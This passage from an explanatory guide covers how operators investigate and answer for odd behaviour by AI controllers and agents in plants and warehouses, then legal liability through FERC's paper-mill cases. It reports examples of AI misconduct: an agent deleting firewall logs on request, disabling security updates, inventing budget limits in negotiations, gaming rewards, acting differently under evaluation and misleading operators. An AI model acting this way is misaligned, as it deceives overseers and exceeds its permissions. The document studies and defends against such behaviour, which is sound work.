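### Making the process safe

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight partner agencies, covers AI in systems that monitor or control physical equipment. It recommends that every process run by AI should be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should also set thresholds for the switch in advance. For example, a cold store might return to its old fixed rules whenever a sensor among the food reads above 4°C for ten minutes. The night shift then doesn't have to work out why the software is behaving oddly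 before switching it off.

The fallback works only if someone can still run the plant without the software, and CISA warns that staff who rely on AI may lose that skill. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* describes a CISA programme on cyberattacks that asks operators to back up critical files and practise switching to manual operation. The same practice prepares staff to switch off a misbehaving optimiser.

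Withdrawing a language-model agent's permissions is safer than telling it to stop. The agent may misread an instruction, but it can't pay a supplier without access to the payment system. In the invented warehouse where robots stopped visiting one station, the supervisor could send robots there on a fixed rota while an engineer investigates. The stop button has to keep working throughout, so any experiment that disables it should be run in a simulator.

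### Recording what happened and saving the evidence

"The robots are avoiding her" is already an explanation. A more useful record of the invented case would be: "Station 3 received 25% of tasks in April, 11% in the first week of May and none in the second. It was open throughout and had orders waiting. The worker pressed the stop button four times in the last week of April." This record doesn't commit the investigator to any cause, and someone else can check it.

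The record should include ordinary days as well as strange ones, because a supervisor who remembers only the days when robots bypassed the station has only anecdotes. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes how the psychologist Herb Terrace examined claims that apes could learn sign language. He documented every interaction between a chimpanzee called Nim and its trainers, and found from the recordings that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they expected.

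CISA advises operators to log the inputs and outputs of AI components with timestamps, under an identity that nobody could confuse with a person's or another machine's. What else to save depends on the system:

- For a model predictive controller, save the plant model, the weights, the limits and the forecasts as the controller received them. A forecast that someone corrected afterwards won't reproduce the original decision.
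- For a learned policy, save its parameters, its training reward and the version of the simulator that trained it.
- For a language-model agent, save the model version, the complete instructions, the text in its context window, the results its tools returned and every message it sent.

This is urgent for systems that keep learning. DeepMind's chiller controller retrained its networks daily, so an engineer who investigated a day later could have examined a different controller from the one that acted.

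An agent may also be able to delete the evidence. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with partners in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, gives a hypothetical example. A malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, because its permissions allow it. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that CISA recommends keeping logs on a separate platform protected against tampering. The advice is meant for cyberattacks, but a log that the agent can't edit also helps an operator investigate odd behaviour with other causes.

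### Rival explanations and what they predict

Six explanations cover most cases. More than one can be true at once.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Fault or bad data | The behaviour follows a sensor, clock or data feed, and ends when someone corrects it |
| Correct response to the objective | The saved inputs lead to the same action again, and the result is what the operator wanted |
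| Specification gaming | The saved inputs lead to the same action again, and the score improves while the real aim suffers |
| Interaction between systems | Each system behaves normally when the others follow fixed rules, and the pattern returns when they run together |
| Plan by a language-model agent | The agent changes its messages and actions when it learns a fact that makes the plan useless |
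| Human or outside interference | The change coincides with a login, an edited setting or altered code, and a clean copy doesn't reproduce it |

The explanations at the top of the table are easy to neglect because they are dull. Summerfield and colleagues criticise the ape researchers for never stating a null hypothesis, a mundane account that the evidence would have to rule out. Terrace supplied one, suggesting that the chimpanzees may have learned only that making lots of signs for food or tickling brought the treat sooner. For an optimiser, the null hypothesis might be that a sensor has a flat battery.

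To detect specification gaming, an operator needs a second measurement. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, built detectors that compare the reward a program receives with a separate measure of what its designers wanted. One detector raises an alarm when the ratio between the two moves too far from its normal value, and another when their correlation drops by more than 0.5. In the cold store, the separate measure could be a thermometer that the controller doesn't use, placed among the food at the back.

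On episodes that experts had labelled, the detectors caught 81.7% of the real cases of gaming, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct. These episodes came from games and simulations, where gaming may be far more common than in a plant. If a fifth of the test episodes involved gaming, the detectors raised false alarms in about 5.6% of the normal ones. With the same error rates, only about 13% of alarms would be correct in a plant where 1% of episodes involve gaming. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that the system is gaming.

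Outside interference can falsify the operator's view of the plant. Edwards (2026), in *Federal Agencies Update Warning on Iranian Cyber Actors Targeting PLCs*, reports on attacks on programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run industrial machines. The attackers tried to load malicious project files and alter the data on operators' displays. A display can therefore show a normal temperature while the process overheats, so the investigator should compare it with an instrument that doesn't share its network. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar problem with a purchasing agent. If an attacker takes over one of the agent's tools, the attacker's payments appear in the logs as legitimate payments by the agent.

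Interference can be innocent. A technician may have moved a sensor during maintenance, or a planner may have changed a delivery time without telling anyone. Checking the change history takes minutes and should come before any experiment.

The investigator should then write down what each explanation predicts for each test before running it. If all the explanations predict the same result, the test is a waste of time. The predictions should come first because people find it easy to fit almost any result to a favourite theory afterwards.

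### Securing the suspected outcome by other means

CISA recommends testing first on purpose-built infrastructure, then on more realistic equipment outside production, and only then on the live system. The first run should try to reproduce the odd behaviour from the saved evidence. If the behaviour doesn't appear, the cause may be something the simulator leaves out, in which case further tests there would reveal little.

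The intervention test guarantees the outcome that a system is suspected of pursuing and checks whether the behaviour stops. For example, an ordering program might build up a large stock of bearings, and the operator might suspect that it is guarding against a shortage. An engineer can then add a supplier to the simulator who delivers any missing bearing within two hours at the normal price, and enter this in the program's model. If the program now orders less, protection against a shortage was probably part of the reason for the large orders.

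If nothing changes, the program may have had another reason, or it may have had two that were each enough to justify the stock, such as protection and a bulk discount. The engineer could test for two reasons by guaranteeing both outcomes at once. Ward and colleagues accept that checking every combination is infeasible, so it makes sense to begin with the outcomes that affect the score most.

The test can also be wrong in the other direction, because an intervention usually changes more than one thing. This was the difficulty with GPT-4 and the translation request. A message that guarantees delivery might reduce a purchasing agent's orders just because it mentions the supplier, so a control run should include a similar message without the guarantee.

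A frozen policy may fail this test even if training selected the behaviour for exactly the outcome being tested. Kenton and colleagues distinguish interventions made before a system settles on its policy, to which it can adapt, from interventions made afterwards, to which it can't. Suppose the bearings program is a frozen policy whose only inputs are current stock and recent sales. Training deducted points for running out of stock, so it selected policies that kept a large buffer. The new supplier changes neither input, so the policy outputs the same orders as before, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that the orders had nothing to do with shortages.

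To find out, the engineer has to run the retraining test described earlier, training several copies with the two-hour supplier and several without it. This is expensive, and an operator who bought the product may need the vendor to do it.

### Changing a price, a penalty or the horizon

Psychologists use a similar test to tell goal-directed actions from habits. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice learned to press a lever for a flavoured drink. Before the test, the researchers let them fill up on either that flavour or a different one. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for. Habitual pressing would have continued, because it doesn't depend on how much the animal currently wants the result. *Motivational control of habits* describes habitual control as retrieving stored values for actions without using a model of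 their consequences, which is close to how a frozen policy works.

The equivalent test for an optimiser is to change a price or a penalty. It works best when the operator first predicts the value at which the behaviour should change. In the invented cold store, cooling before the afternoon price peak took 20% more energy than holding the temperature through it, so cooling early saves money only if the peak price is more than 1.2 times the earlier price. A controller that cools early to save money should therefore do so at a ratio of 1.3 but not at 1.1. If a stuck valve were causing the early cooling, changing the price would be unlikely to affect it.

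This test misleads if the change doesn't reach the system. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, re-examined experiments in which people pressed keys to earn snacks. The experimenters let participants eat one snack until it should have lost its appeal, and interpreted continued key presses for that snack as habit. But some participants may still have wanted the food, perhaps to eat later. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money instead, and turned one of the rewards into a loss. Among their 107 participants, far fewer seemed to act from habit. Those who did tended to be people for whom the change of value had been less effective, including some who had misunderstood the instructions.

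An engineer should also confirm that the new price appears in the controller's logged inputs. The finance department may have entered it in the billing system while the controller still uses last month's tariff. If the company runs twelve cold stores, the engineer should check each one, because a strong response from a few controllers can make the average look convincing even if the rest never received the new price.

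Shortening the planning horizon tests whether the behaviour is preparation for something later. The cold-store controller should stop pre-cooling if the operator cuts its horizon to one hour. A planning program that inflates its factory's electricity baseline should stop once its horizon no longer covers the event days on which the higher baseline earns money.

However, shortening the horizon can itself create odd behaviour. A program that plans only one hour ahead may run a tank almost dry because the shortage would come later. Some controllers also assign a value to the state at the end of the horizon, such as a value for leftover stock, and this can preserve long-term behaviour even when the horizon is shortened. A frozen policy has no horizon to shorten while it runs, so the engineer would have to retrain it with a lower discount factor. Since the horizon can also affect whether a controller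 is stable, the test belongs in a simulator.

### Freezing an estimate or replacing a component

Many optimisers rely on other software to update their estimates of things like travel time or expected demand. If the behaviour disappears when an engineer holds one estimate at its old value, it depended on the change in that estimate, but the test doesn't show why the estimate changed. A travel time may have doubled because an aisle is slower or because a clock is wrong. The behaviour may also continue during the test, even if it depends on the estimate, because a second program keeps its own copy and is still updating it.

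Replaying an incident with one component replaced helps to locate an interaction between components. In the supply chain described earlier, a shop sold 10% more than usual for one week, and the factory at the top of the chain received an order 27% above normal. An engineer could replace the wholesaler's software with a rule that orders exactly what the wholesaler has sold. The wholesaler then passes on the order for 114 cartons unchanged, the distributor orders about 120, and the excess at the factory falls from 27% to 20%. Replacing the distributor's software instead gives the same result. An engineer who tried only one of these replacements might blame that company for the whole problem.

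A serious weakness of replaying old logs is that the other systems in them can't react. If an engineer replaces one haulage company's pricing program but replays the rival's recorded prices, the rival will seem to ignore every price cut. To study how the two programs interact, the engineer has to run both in the simulator. Language-model agents also need many runs, because their orders can differ widely between runs even when demand is identical.

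### Clarifying the instruction

A language-model agent's odd behaviour may come from a vague instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. The operator could rewrite the instruction to say that updates must be installed within seven days and that planned restarts don't count as downtime. If the agent then installs the updates, the old wording was probably at least part of the cause. If it doesn't, the operator should check whether it has permission to restart the system before suspecting anything worse.

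An agent that obeys a reworded rule about restarts may still have been following a plan before the change. It may also infer from the new wording that someone is watching. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, so the investigator should compare the test results with later, unannounced samples of ordinary work. As a control, the investigator can also reword the instructions without changing the rule about restarts.

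An investigator who asks the agent "Why were you hoarding bearings?" has already suggested the motive they are trying to establish. Summerfield and colleagues recall Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by stamping its hoof, until someone discovered that it was using its trainer's breathing as a cue to stop. A neutral request, such as asking the agent to list the figures behind the order, gives fewer cues, and the investigator can check the answer against the log.

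### The case of the stop button

The invented warehouse shows how several tests work together. The station has three others like it, and each normally receives about a quarter of the tasks. The change history contains no edited settings or unusual logins, and the sensors work. The fleet planner favours stations with a short service time, which is the time a robot spends there. After each visit, separate software updates the estimate:

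new estimate = 0.75 × old estimate + 0.25 × latest time.

An ordinary visit takes 40 seconds. When the worker presses the stop button, the robot stands still for 240 seconds, and the software records the whole wait as service time. One stop therefore raises the estimate from 40 to 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 240 = 90 seconds.

An engineer loads the saved planner into a simulator and gives it 200 tasks. The planner assigns them in one batch, so new visits can't correct the estimate during the test. The engineer runs four versions:

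| Run | Station observed | Its share of 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No stop | Station 3 | 25% |
| One stop at station 3 | Station 3 | 9% |
| One stop at station 3, with its estimate frozen at 40 seconds | Station 3 | 24% |
| A 240-second delay at station 1, with no stop anywhere | Station 1 | 9% |

The fall from 25% to 9% is too large to be chance. If each task independently had a 25% probability of going to station 3, the standard error of the station's share would be √(0.25 × 0.75 / 200), or about 3.1 percentage points. The fall of 16 points is more than five times that. The tasks aren't independent, because the planner assigns them together, so the engineer should also repeat the runs with different sets of orders.

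In the run with the frozen estimate, the stop still happens but no longer changes the estimate, and the robots continue to visit the station. In the run with the artificial delay, there is no stop, but the delay changes an estimate as a stop would, and the robots stay away from station 1. Together, these runs are strong evidence that the planner responds to recorded service times, not to the button or the worker.

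The intervention test alone would have been misleading here. Suppose the engineer had made stops impossible at station 3 in the simulator but left the estimate at 90 seconds. The robots would have kept neglecting the station, suggesting that they weren't avoiding stops. But a system that had learned to avoid stops might have done the same, because it would have needed new visits to detect that the stops had ended.

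The formula also explains why the problem lasted. After a single stop, each ordinary visit removes a quarter of the excess, so eight visits reduce it from 50 seconds to about 5. But if two more stops follow before any ordinary visit, the estimate rises to about 156 seconds. Once the planner sends no robots, it receives no new times, so the estimate stays high even if the worker never presses the button again.

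The planner avoids slow stations, and nothing in the tests suggests that it is trying to avoid being stopped. But a worker who presses the stop button still gets fewer robots, and if her pay or reputation depends on how many items she picks, she may hesitate to press it the next time someone is in danger. The company has to change the system even though the planner works as designed.

One solution is to stop the service clock whenever someone presses the button, and to log the stop separately. This keeps the rest of the visit in the records, whereas deleting interrupted trips can bias the estimate. The planner could also send a robot to every open station at least once every 20 minutes, so that it can correct a wrong estimate. The worker pressed the button because robots arrived faster than she could clear them. Neither change fixes that, so the operator also needs to limit how many robots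 can wait at a station.

The engineer can then repeat the four runs. Station 3 should keep about a quarter of the tasks after a stop, and a real delay should still reduce a station's share. If it no longer does, the repair has probably gone too far, and the planner will send robots into blocked aisles.

### Choosing a response

After fixing a fault or bad data, the operator also needs to check whether the software has learned from the bad data. Replacing a sensor doesn't correct a model trained on a month of the old sensor's false readings. The operator may need to restore an earlier version, which is why CISA advises keeping a record of a known good state.

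If the behaviour is a correct response to the objective, the operator may only need to explain it to the staff. Workers who know that the cold store cools early to avoid the afternoon price are less likely to override it. But a response can be correct for the objective as written and still be unacceptable, as it was with the stop button. In that case the operator has to change the objective or the estimates that feed it.

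Specification gaming calls for a new objective or a better proxy. A new measurement may take weeks to arrange, but hard limits can contain the behaviour until then. These limits should work outside the optimiser, for example in a safety relay or a payment system. If the limit were only a penalty inside the objective, the optimiser could still choose the behaviour whenever the gain exceeded the penalty. For a language-model agent, a payment system that blocks transfers above €500 is more dependable than a written instruction to stay under that amount. A spending cap also helped the agents in the Beer Game.

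When the trouble comes from systems interacting, replacing one of them may do little to fix it. Operators can separate the systems by giving each one less to react to. A supplier could forecast from customers' real purchases instead of from the orders it receives, or two pricing programs could update at different times without seeing each other's latest price. Separation also helps defend against intruders, though Infosecurity Magazine quotes the head of a security company warning that isolation alone won't stop an attacker who is already inside.

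If a language-model agent has planned something harmful, a clearer instruction is worth trying, but the operator should also reduce what the agent can do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. CISA goes further for physical plants and says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Many companies that already let agents move stock or pay carriers would have to decide whether those tasks still count as low-risk.

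Withdrawing the system is the right response when the possible harm is severe and the operator can neither explain nor limit the behaviour. Preparation makes this easier. CISA advises buyers to negotiate contracts that specify when AI features can be disabled, and to keep control of that decision. An operator who can't switch off the vendor's optimiser without also losing the alarms may put up with dangerous behaviour for too long.

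How quickly an operator should act depends mostly on how much harm the behaviour could do and how long it will persist. Suppose an agent writes down a plan to deceive an office paper supplier, but it can spend only €200 and a person approves every message. Suppose also that a faulty sensor is letting a reactor warm by half a degree an hour, and the reactor is four degrees below its safety limit. The reactor is more urgent because it will reach that limit in eight hours, although the agent's plan sounds more sinister.

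Whether the odd behaviour persists depends on whether the software can find a way around a limit, as the program that hoarded components did. If it can, the operator should expect to monitor it after the first repair.

The label matters more when there is good evidence that an agent is misleading its operator, because the operator can then no longer rely on the agent's reports to judge the harm or whether the repair has worked. Until the operator can check those reports against records the agent can't change, it is safer to assume the harm could be larger than it appears.

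## Who answers for behaviour that no person intended

Even after an operator finds out why software behaved oddly, someone may have to pay for damage, return money or answer to a regulator. A court can't punish a pricing program, so it looks for a person or company responsible for what the program did. Some laws require proof of that party's intent or knowledge, while others apply regardless of intent.

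### What courts use intent for

In *The Phantom Agent*, the legal scholars Gervais and Nay argue that the law uses intent to allocate responsibility, and that legal intent has never simply described a person's state of mind. They discuss an American contract case in which a man claimed he had agreed to sell his farm only as a joke. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct would have convinced a reasonable buyer that he was serious.

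Criminal law uses intent to decide how much blame someone deserves. The Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal statutes, distinguishes four levels: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. A reckless person consciously takes a substantial and unjustifiable risk, while a negligent person fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. In claims for compensation, a court may find intent if the defendant was substantially certain that harm would follow, which is close to what Ashton calls oblique intent.

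Courts usually infer these mental states from conduct and circumstances. With companies, they also attribute an employee's state of mind to the company or combine what several employees knew. One employee might know that a generator is off, while another knows that the grid operator is measuring the factory's consumption that week. A court could treat the company as knowing both facts, though not every American court accepts combined knowledge as proof of intent.

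Gervais and Nay conclude that courts can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose without treating the system as a person. Responsibility goes to the people or companies that deployed it. If a company tells an AI purchasing agent to get the best available terms, and the agent signs a contract the company regrets, the company will usually be bound, because it chose to delegate the decision and knows more than the supplier about what its software might do.

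The same reasoning can apply to false statements. A company generally answers for misrepresentations that its agents make within their authority. In Gervais and Nay's 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, AI agents invented budget limits that nobody had given them. An AI coding tool largely designed, ran and first evaluated these experiments, so they need to be repeated independently, but the invented quotes in Vending-Bench are further evidence of the same behaviour.

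### Whether opaque systems leave a gap

Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, is more pessimistic about existing law. If nobody can tell how a neural network reached a decision, a court may not be able to establish what the network's user intended or could have foreseen. Bathaee proposes relaxing the usual tests when a system is opaque or runs without supervision, and keeping them when people supervise a system they can understand.

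Gervais and Nay accept that criminal law has a gap when, for example, a trading program finds a manipulative strategy that no programmer or user had in mind. They focus on the decision to deploy the program and reject the idea that the machine itself is guilty. A person may be reckless if they release a system into a risky setting knowing that it pursues its objective in ways nobody can fully control. Someone who deliberately avoids testing the system may be wilfully blind, which courts can treat as equivalent to knowledge.

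This closes only part of the gap. Almost everyone who buys a learned controller knows it might do something unexpected, but that knowledge alone seems too vague to count as awareness of a substantial risk of fraud. A written warning about a particular payment rule would be much stronger evidence. Opacity may also matter less than Bathaee suggests when the behaviour leaves an obvious trace, such as payments for electricity savings that never happened.

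### The paper mills that inflated their baselines

The invented factory described earlier made money by using extra electricity while the grid operator measured its baseline. Two real paper mills in Maine did something similar in 2007, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates American wholesale electricity markets, pursued both. People devised the mills' schemes, so the cases show what a regulator looks for when it has to prove intent.

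Lincoln Paper and Tissue used about 20 MW of electricity, some of it from its own generator. According to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013), the mill cut the generator's output by about 3 MW from 7 am to 6 pm on the five days used to set its baseline, and bought the missing power from the grid for about $10,000. It then ran the generator normally, so its purchases fell below the baseline and looked like savings. The grid operator, ISO New England, paid $5,015 for the first day.

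The programme recalculated each customer's baseline daily, but left out days when it accepted the customer's offer to cut consumption. Lincoln offered cuts at the minimum price almost every working day, and the grid operator nearly always accepted them, so the inflated baseline lasted for months. ISO New England paid $445,901 in total, of which Lincoln received $379,016.

FERC had to establish three things: a fraudulent scheme or misrepresentation, a reckless, knowing or intentional state of mind, and a connection with electricity sales that it regulates. It inferred intent from several facts:

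- Cutting the generator's output lost money, and the mill did it only during the hours that counted towards the baseline.
- Lincoln asked twice whether accepted offers would freeze its baseline.
- It stayed silent after two messages from Constellation, the company that had enrolled it, one of which raised concerns about inflated baselines.
- Its chief executive testified that the mill probably wouldn't have cut the generator's output if it hadn't joined the programme.

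The chief executive's answer resembles the result of an intervention test, because it concerns what the mill would have done without the suspected reason.

Lincoln replied that no rule prohibited its conduct, that the programme was confusing, and that it had hidden nothing from Constellation, which could see its meter data. It also said it hadn't considered the generator reliable enough to count as part of normal operations. FERC found no record from the time to support this explanation, and noted that the mill had relied on the generator before, during and after the baseline period. It held that conduct can be fraudulent without breaking a specific rule. Because it found Lincoln had acted intentionally, it didn't decide whether recklessness would have been enough.

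FERC ordered a $5 million penalty and repayment of the $379,016. Lincoln didn't pay, FERC went to court, and the mill filed for bankruptcy before any trial. In the settlement described in FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016), Lincoln accepted the facts but neither admitted nor denied fraud, so neither Lincoln nor a court confirmed FERC's finding of fraud. FERC received claims against the bankrupt company for both amounts but was unlikely to recover them in full.

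Competitive Energy Services, an energy consultancy, proposed the scheme at the larger Rumford mill. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) records that senior managers repeatedly asked whether the plan was legitimate. The consultancy, which stood to receive 5% of the revenue, told them it was. The managers then let the consultancy run the mill's daily participation. Rumford expected to spend $120,000 on extra electricity during the baseline period and recover it within a week.

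Rumford agreed to a $10 million penalty and to repay $2.84 million, again without admitting or denying fraud. Because Rumford was bankrupt, FERC accepted $3.04 million for both, which left $200,000 for the penalty. In its *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013), FERC found that the consultancy had also broken the rule against manipulation. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program* (2013) puts the consultancy's penalty at $7.5 million and that of its managing member, Richard Silkman, at $1.25 million. They contested the case for years. In January 2019, a court rejected their argument that FERC had sued too late, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Wins Statute of Limitations Fight in Market Manipulation Enforcement Case*.

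Regulators can also hold an intermediary responsible. In a later case, the industrial gas company Linde took part in a similar programme through the utility NIPSCO. Under its settlement with FERC, Linde agreed to return $48.5 million and pay a $10.5 million penalty. Utility Dive reports that FERC considered NIPSCO responsible for Linde's conduct because NIPSCO was the registered market participant.

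### If a controller had found the scheme

Suppose a mill's generator is run by a learned controller that was rewarded in training for low energy costs and high payments from the grid operator. The controller cuts the generator's output during the baseline days, and no manager notices. The grid operator receives the same false baseline as it did from Lincoln. The mill also takes the same losses during those hours, which suggests that the higher baseline was the reason for the behaviour. But this evidence is about the controller and its training, and doesn't establish that anyone at the mill knew.

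FERC would have to look for knowledge or recklessness elsewhere. For example, an engineer may have seen the trick in a simulator and approved the controller because it earned more, or a vendor may have warned that the reward encouraged inflated baselines. If nobody had such information, a finding of fraud would be much harder to justify. The mill might still have to return the money if the programme's rules required a real reduction. In its action against American Efficient, a company that sold energy savings, FERC found a breach of market rules as well as manipulation.

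Responsibility changes once a person discovers the behaviour. Suppose the mill receives $4,000 a day for 40 working days before an analyst reports the false baseline to the energy manager. The manager leaves the controller running, and the mill collects another $160,000 over the next 40 working days. With each new offer, the mill tells the grid operator that it is ready to cut consumption, although the manager knows it won't. The mill therefore probably collected the second $160,000 knowingly. The manager's knowledge doesn't prove that anyone knew about the false baseline before the report, but the decision to keep quiet could make a court doubt claims of ignorance.

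Asking the vendor for reassurance may not be enough. Rumford's managers asked questions and received confident answers from a consultancy that profited from the plan. A manager in the same position could ask the grid operator instead, and suspend the offers until it replies.

### Matching prices without an agreement

Competition law leaves a different gap. In the invented haulage example, two learning programs kept prices high without exchanging a message. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and American courts have long held that rivals don't break it merely by watching and following each other's prices. If the haulage managers discover the pattern and leave the programs running, their knowledge of the high prices doesn't by itself amount to an agreement, although knowledge can supply the missing element of fraud.

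An agreement between competitors is easier to allege when they use the same software. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, for using confidential data from competing landlords. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would stop the software from using rivals' confidential data to set current rents and limit training to data at least 12 months old. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had separately licensed the same pricing software. The licences didn't restrict the hotels' freedom to set their own prices, and the appeal didn't depend on an agreement among the hotels.

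Since January 2026, California law has prohibited using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing a business into adopting an algorithm's recommended price. The law covers software that two or more businesses use and that draws on competitors' data, so two haulage companies with separate programs would probably fall outside it.

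EU law prohibits "concerted practices" as well as agreements, which covers some looser forms of coordination. In the *Eturas* case (2016), the operator of a Lithuanian booking system told travel agencies that it would cap their online discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting. A company's silence can therefore count against it after some communication, but parallel prices alone are usually not enough to prove coordination.

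The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors say that a company remains liable for a pricing algorithm under its control, much as it is for an employee. If two language-model agents email each other and agree to raise prices, their owners can't expect to avoid liability by blaming the software. The emails would be evidence of communication, which is missing in the case of the haulage programs.

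### Duties that apply whatever the intent

Much of safety law doesn't require an intention to cause harm. The EU's AI Act requires measures such as risk management, logging and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. These include safety components used in operating electricity, gas and water supplies, and systems that assign work according to workers' behaviour or personal traits. A 2026 amendment delayed these requirements until 2 December 2027 for listed uses like these, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An ordinary stock-ordering program will often fall outside both groups.

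The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning behaviour that can change through learning. Their control systems must not make them act outside their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. A manufacturer can't satisfy these requirements by proving that nobody intended a dangerous movement.

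The new EU Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale when they decide whether it is defective. People can claim compensation for injuries and certain losses, but the directive doesn't cover a factory's lost production or damage to property used only for business.

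EU law makes employers responsible for workers' safety in every aspect related to the work, even when they bring in outside specialists. US employers must keep workplaces free from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. These duties could apply in the invented warehouse, because a worker who loses robots whenever she presses the stop button may hesitate to press it in an emergency. Once an engineer has reported this, the company would find it hard to argue that nobody had recognised the danger.

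### What to put in an incident report

The technical record described earlier explains what the software did. An incident report should also allow a reader to work out who was responsible for it, and should therefore include:

- the objective, its constraints and any training reward, with the name of the person who approved each version;
- what the vendor or consultant promised, and who checked it;
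- every warning, with its date, its recipient and the response;
- when each responsible person learned of the behaviour, and who decided to stop it or leave it running;
- the money received or harm caused before and after that date.

An incident report should give specific facts rather than a judgement such as "The controller cheated the grid operator." For example, it could say: "From 3 to 7 June, the controller cut generator output by 3 MW between 7 am and 6 pm. Its reward included payments measured against a baseline set on those days. The energy manager approved the reward on 12 March and learned of the cuts on 1 August." If engineers have run an intervention test, the report should also state what they changed and what the controller then did.

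In *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, Kim (2023) warns that treating AI as a human-like, autonomous actor can mislead people who assess liability. She argues that the main difficulty is tracing harm back through the conduct of many people. A report that blames the controller makes this harder, because readers may stop looking for the person who chose the reward or ignored a warning.

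A precise record can also be used against the company that wrote it, so managers may be tempted to leave out dates or avoid asking who knew. Taking legal advice on how to handle the report is sensible, but deliberately not investigating could itself support a finding of wilful blindness.
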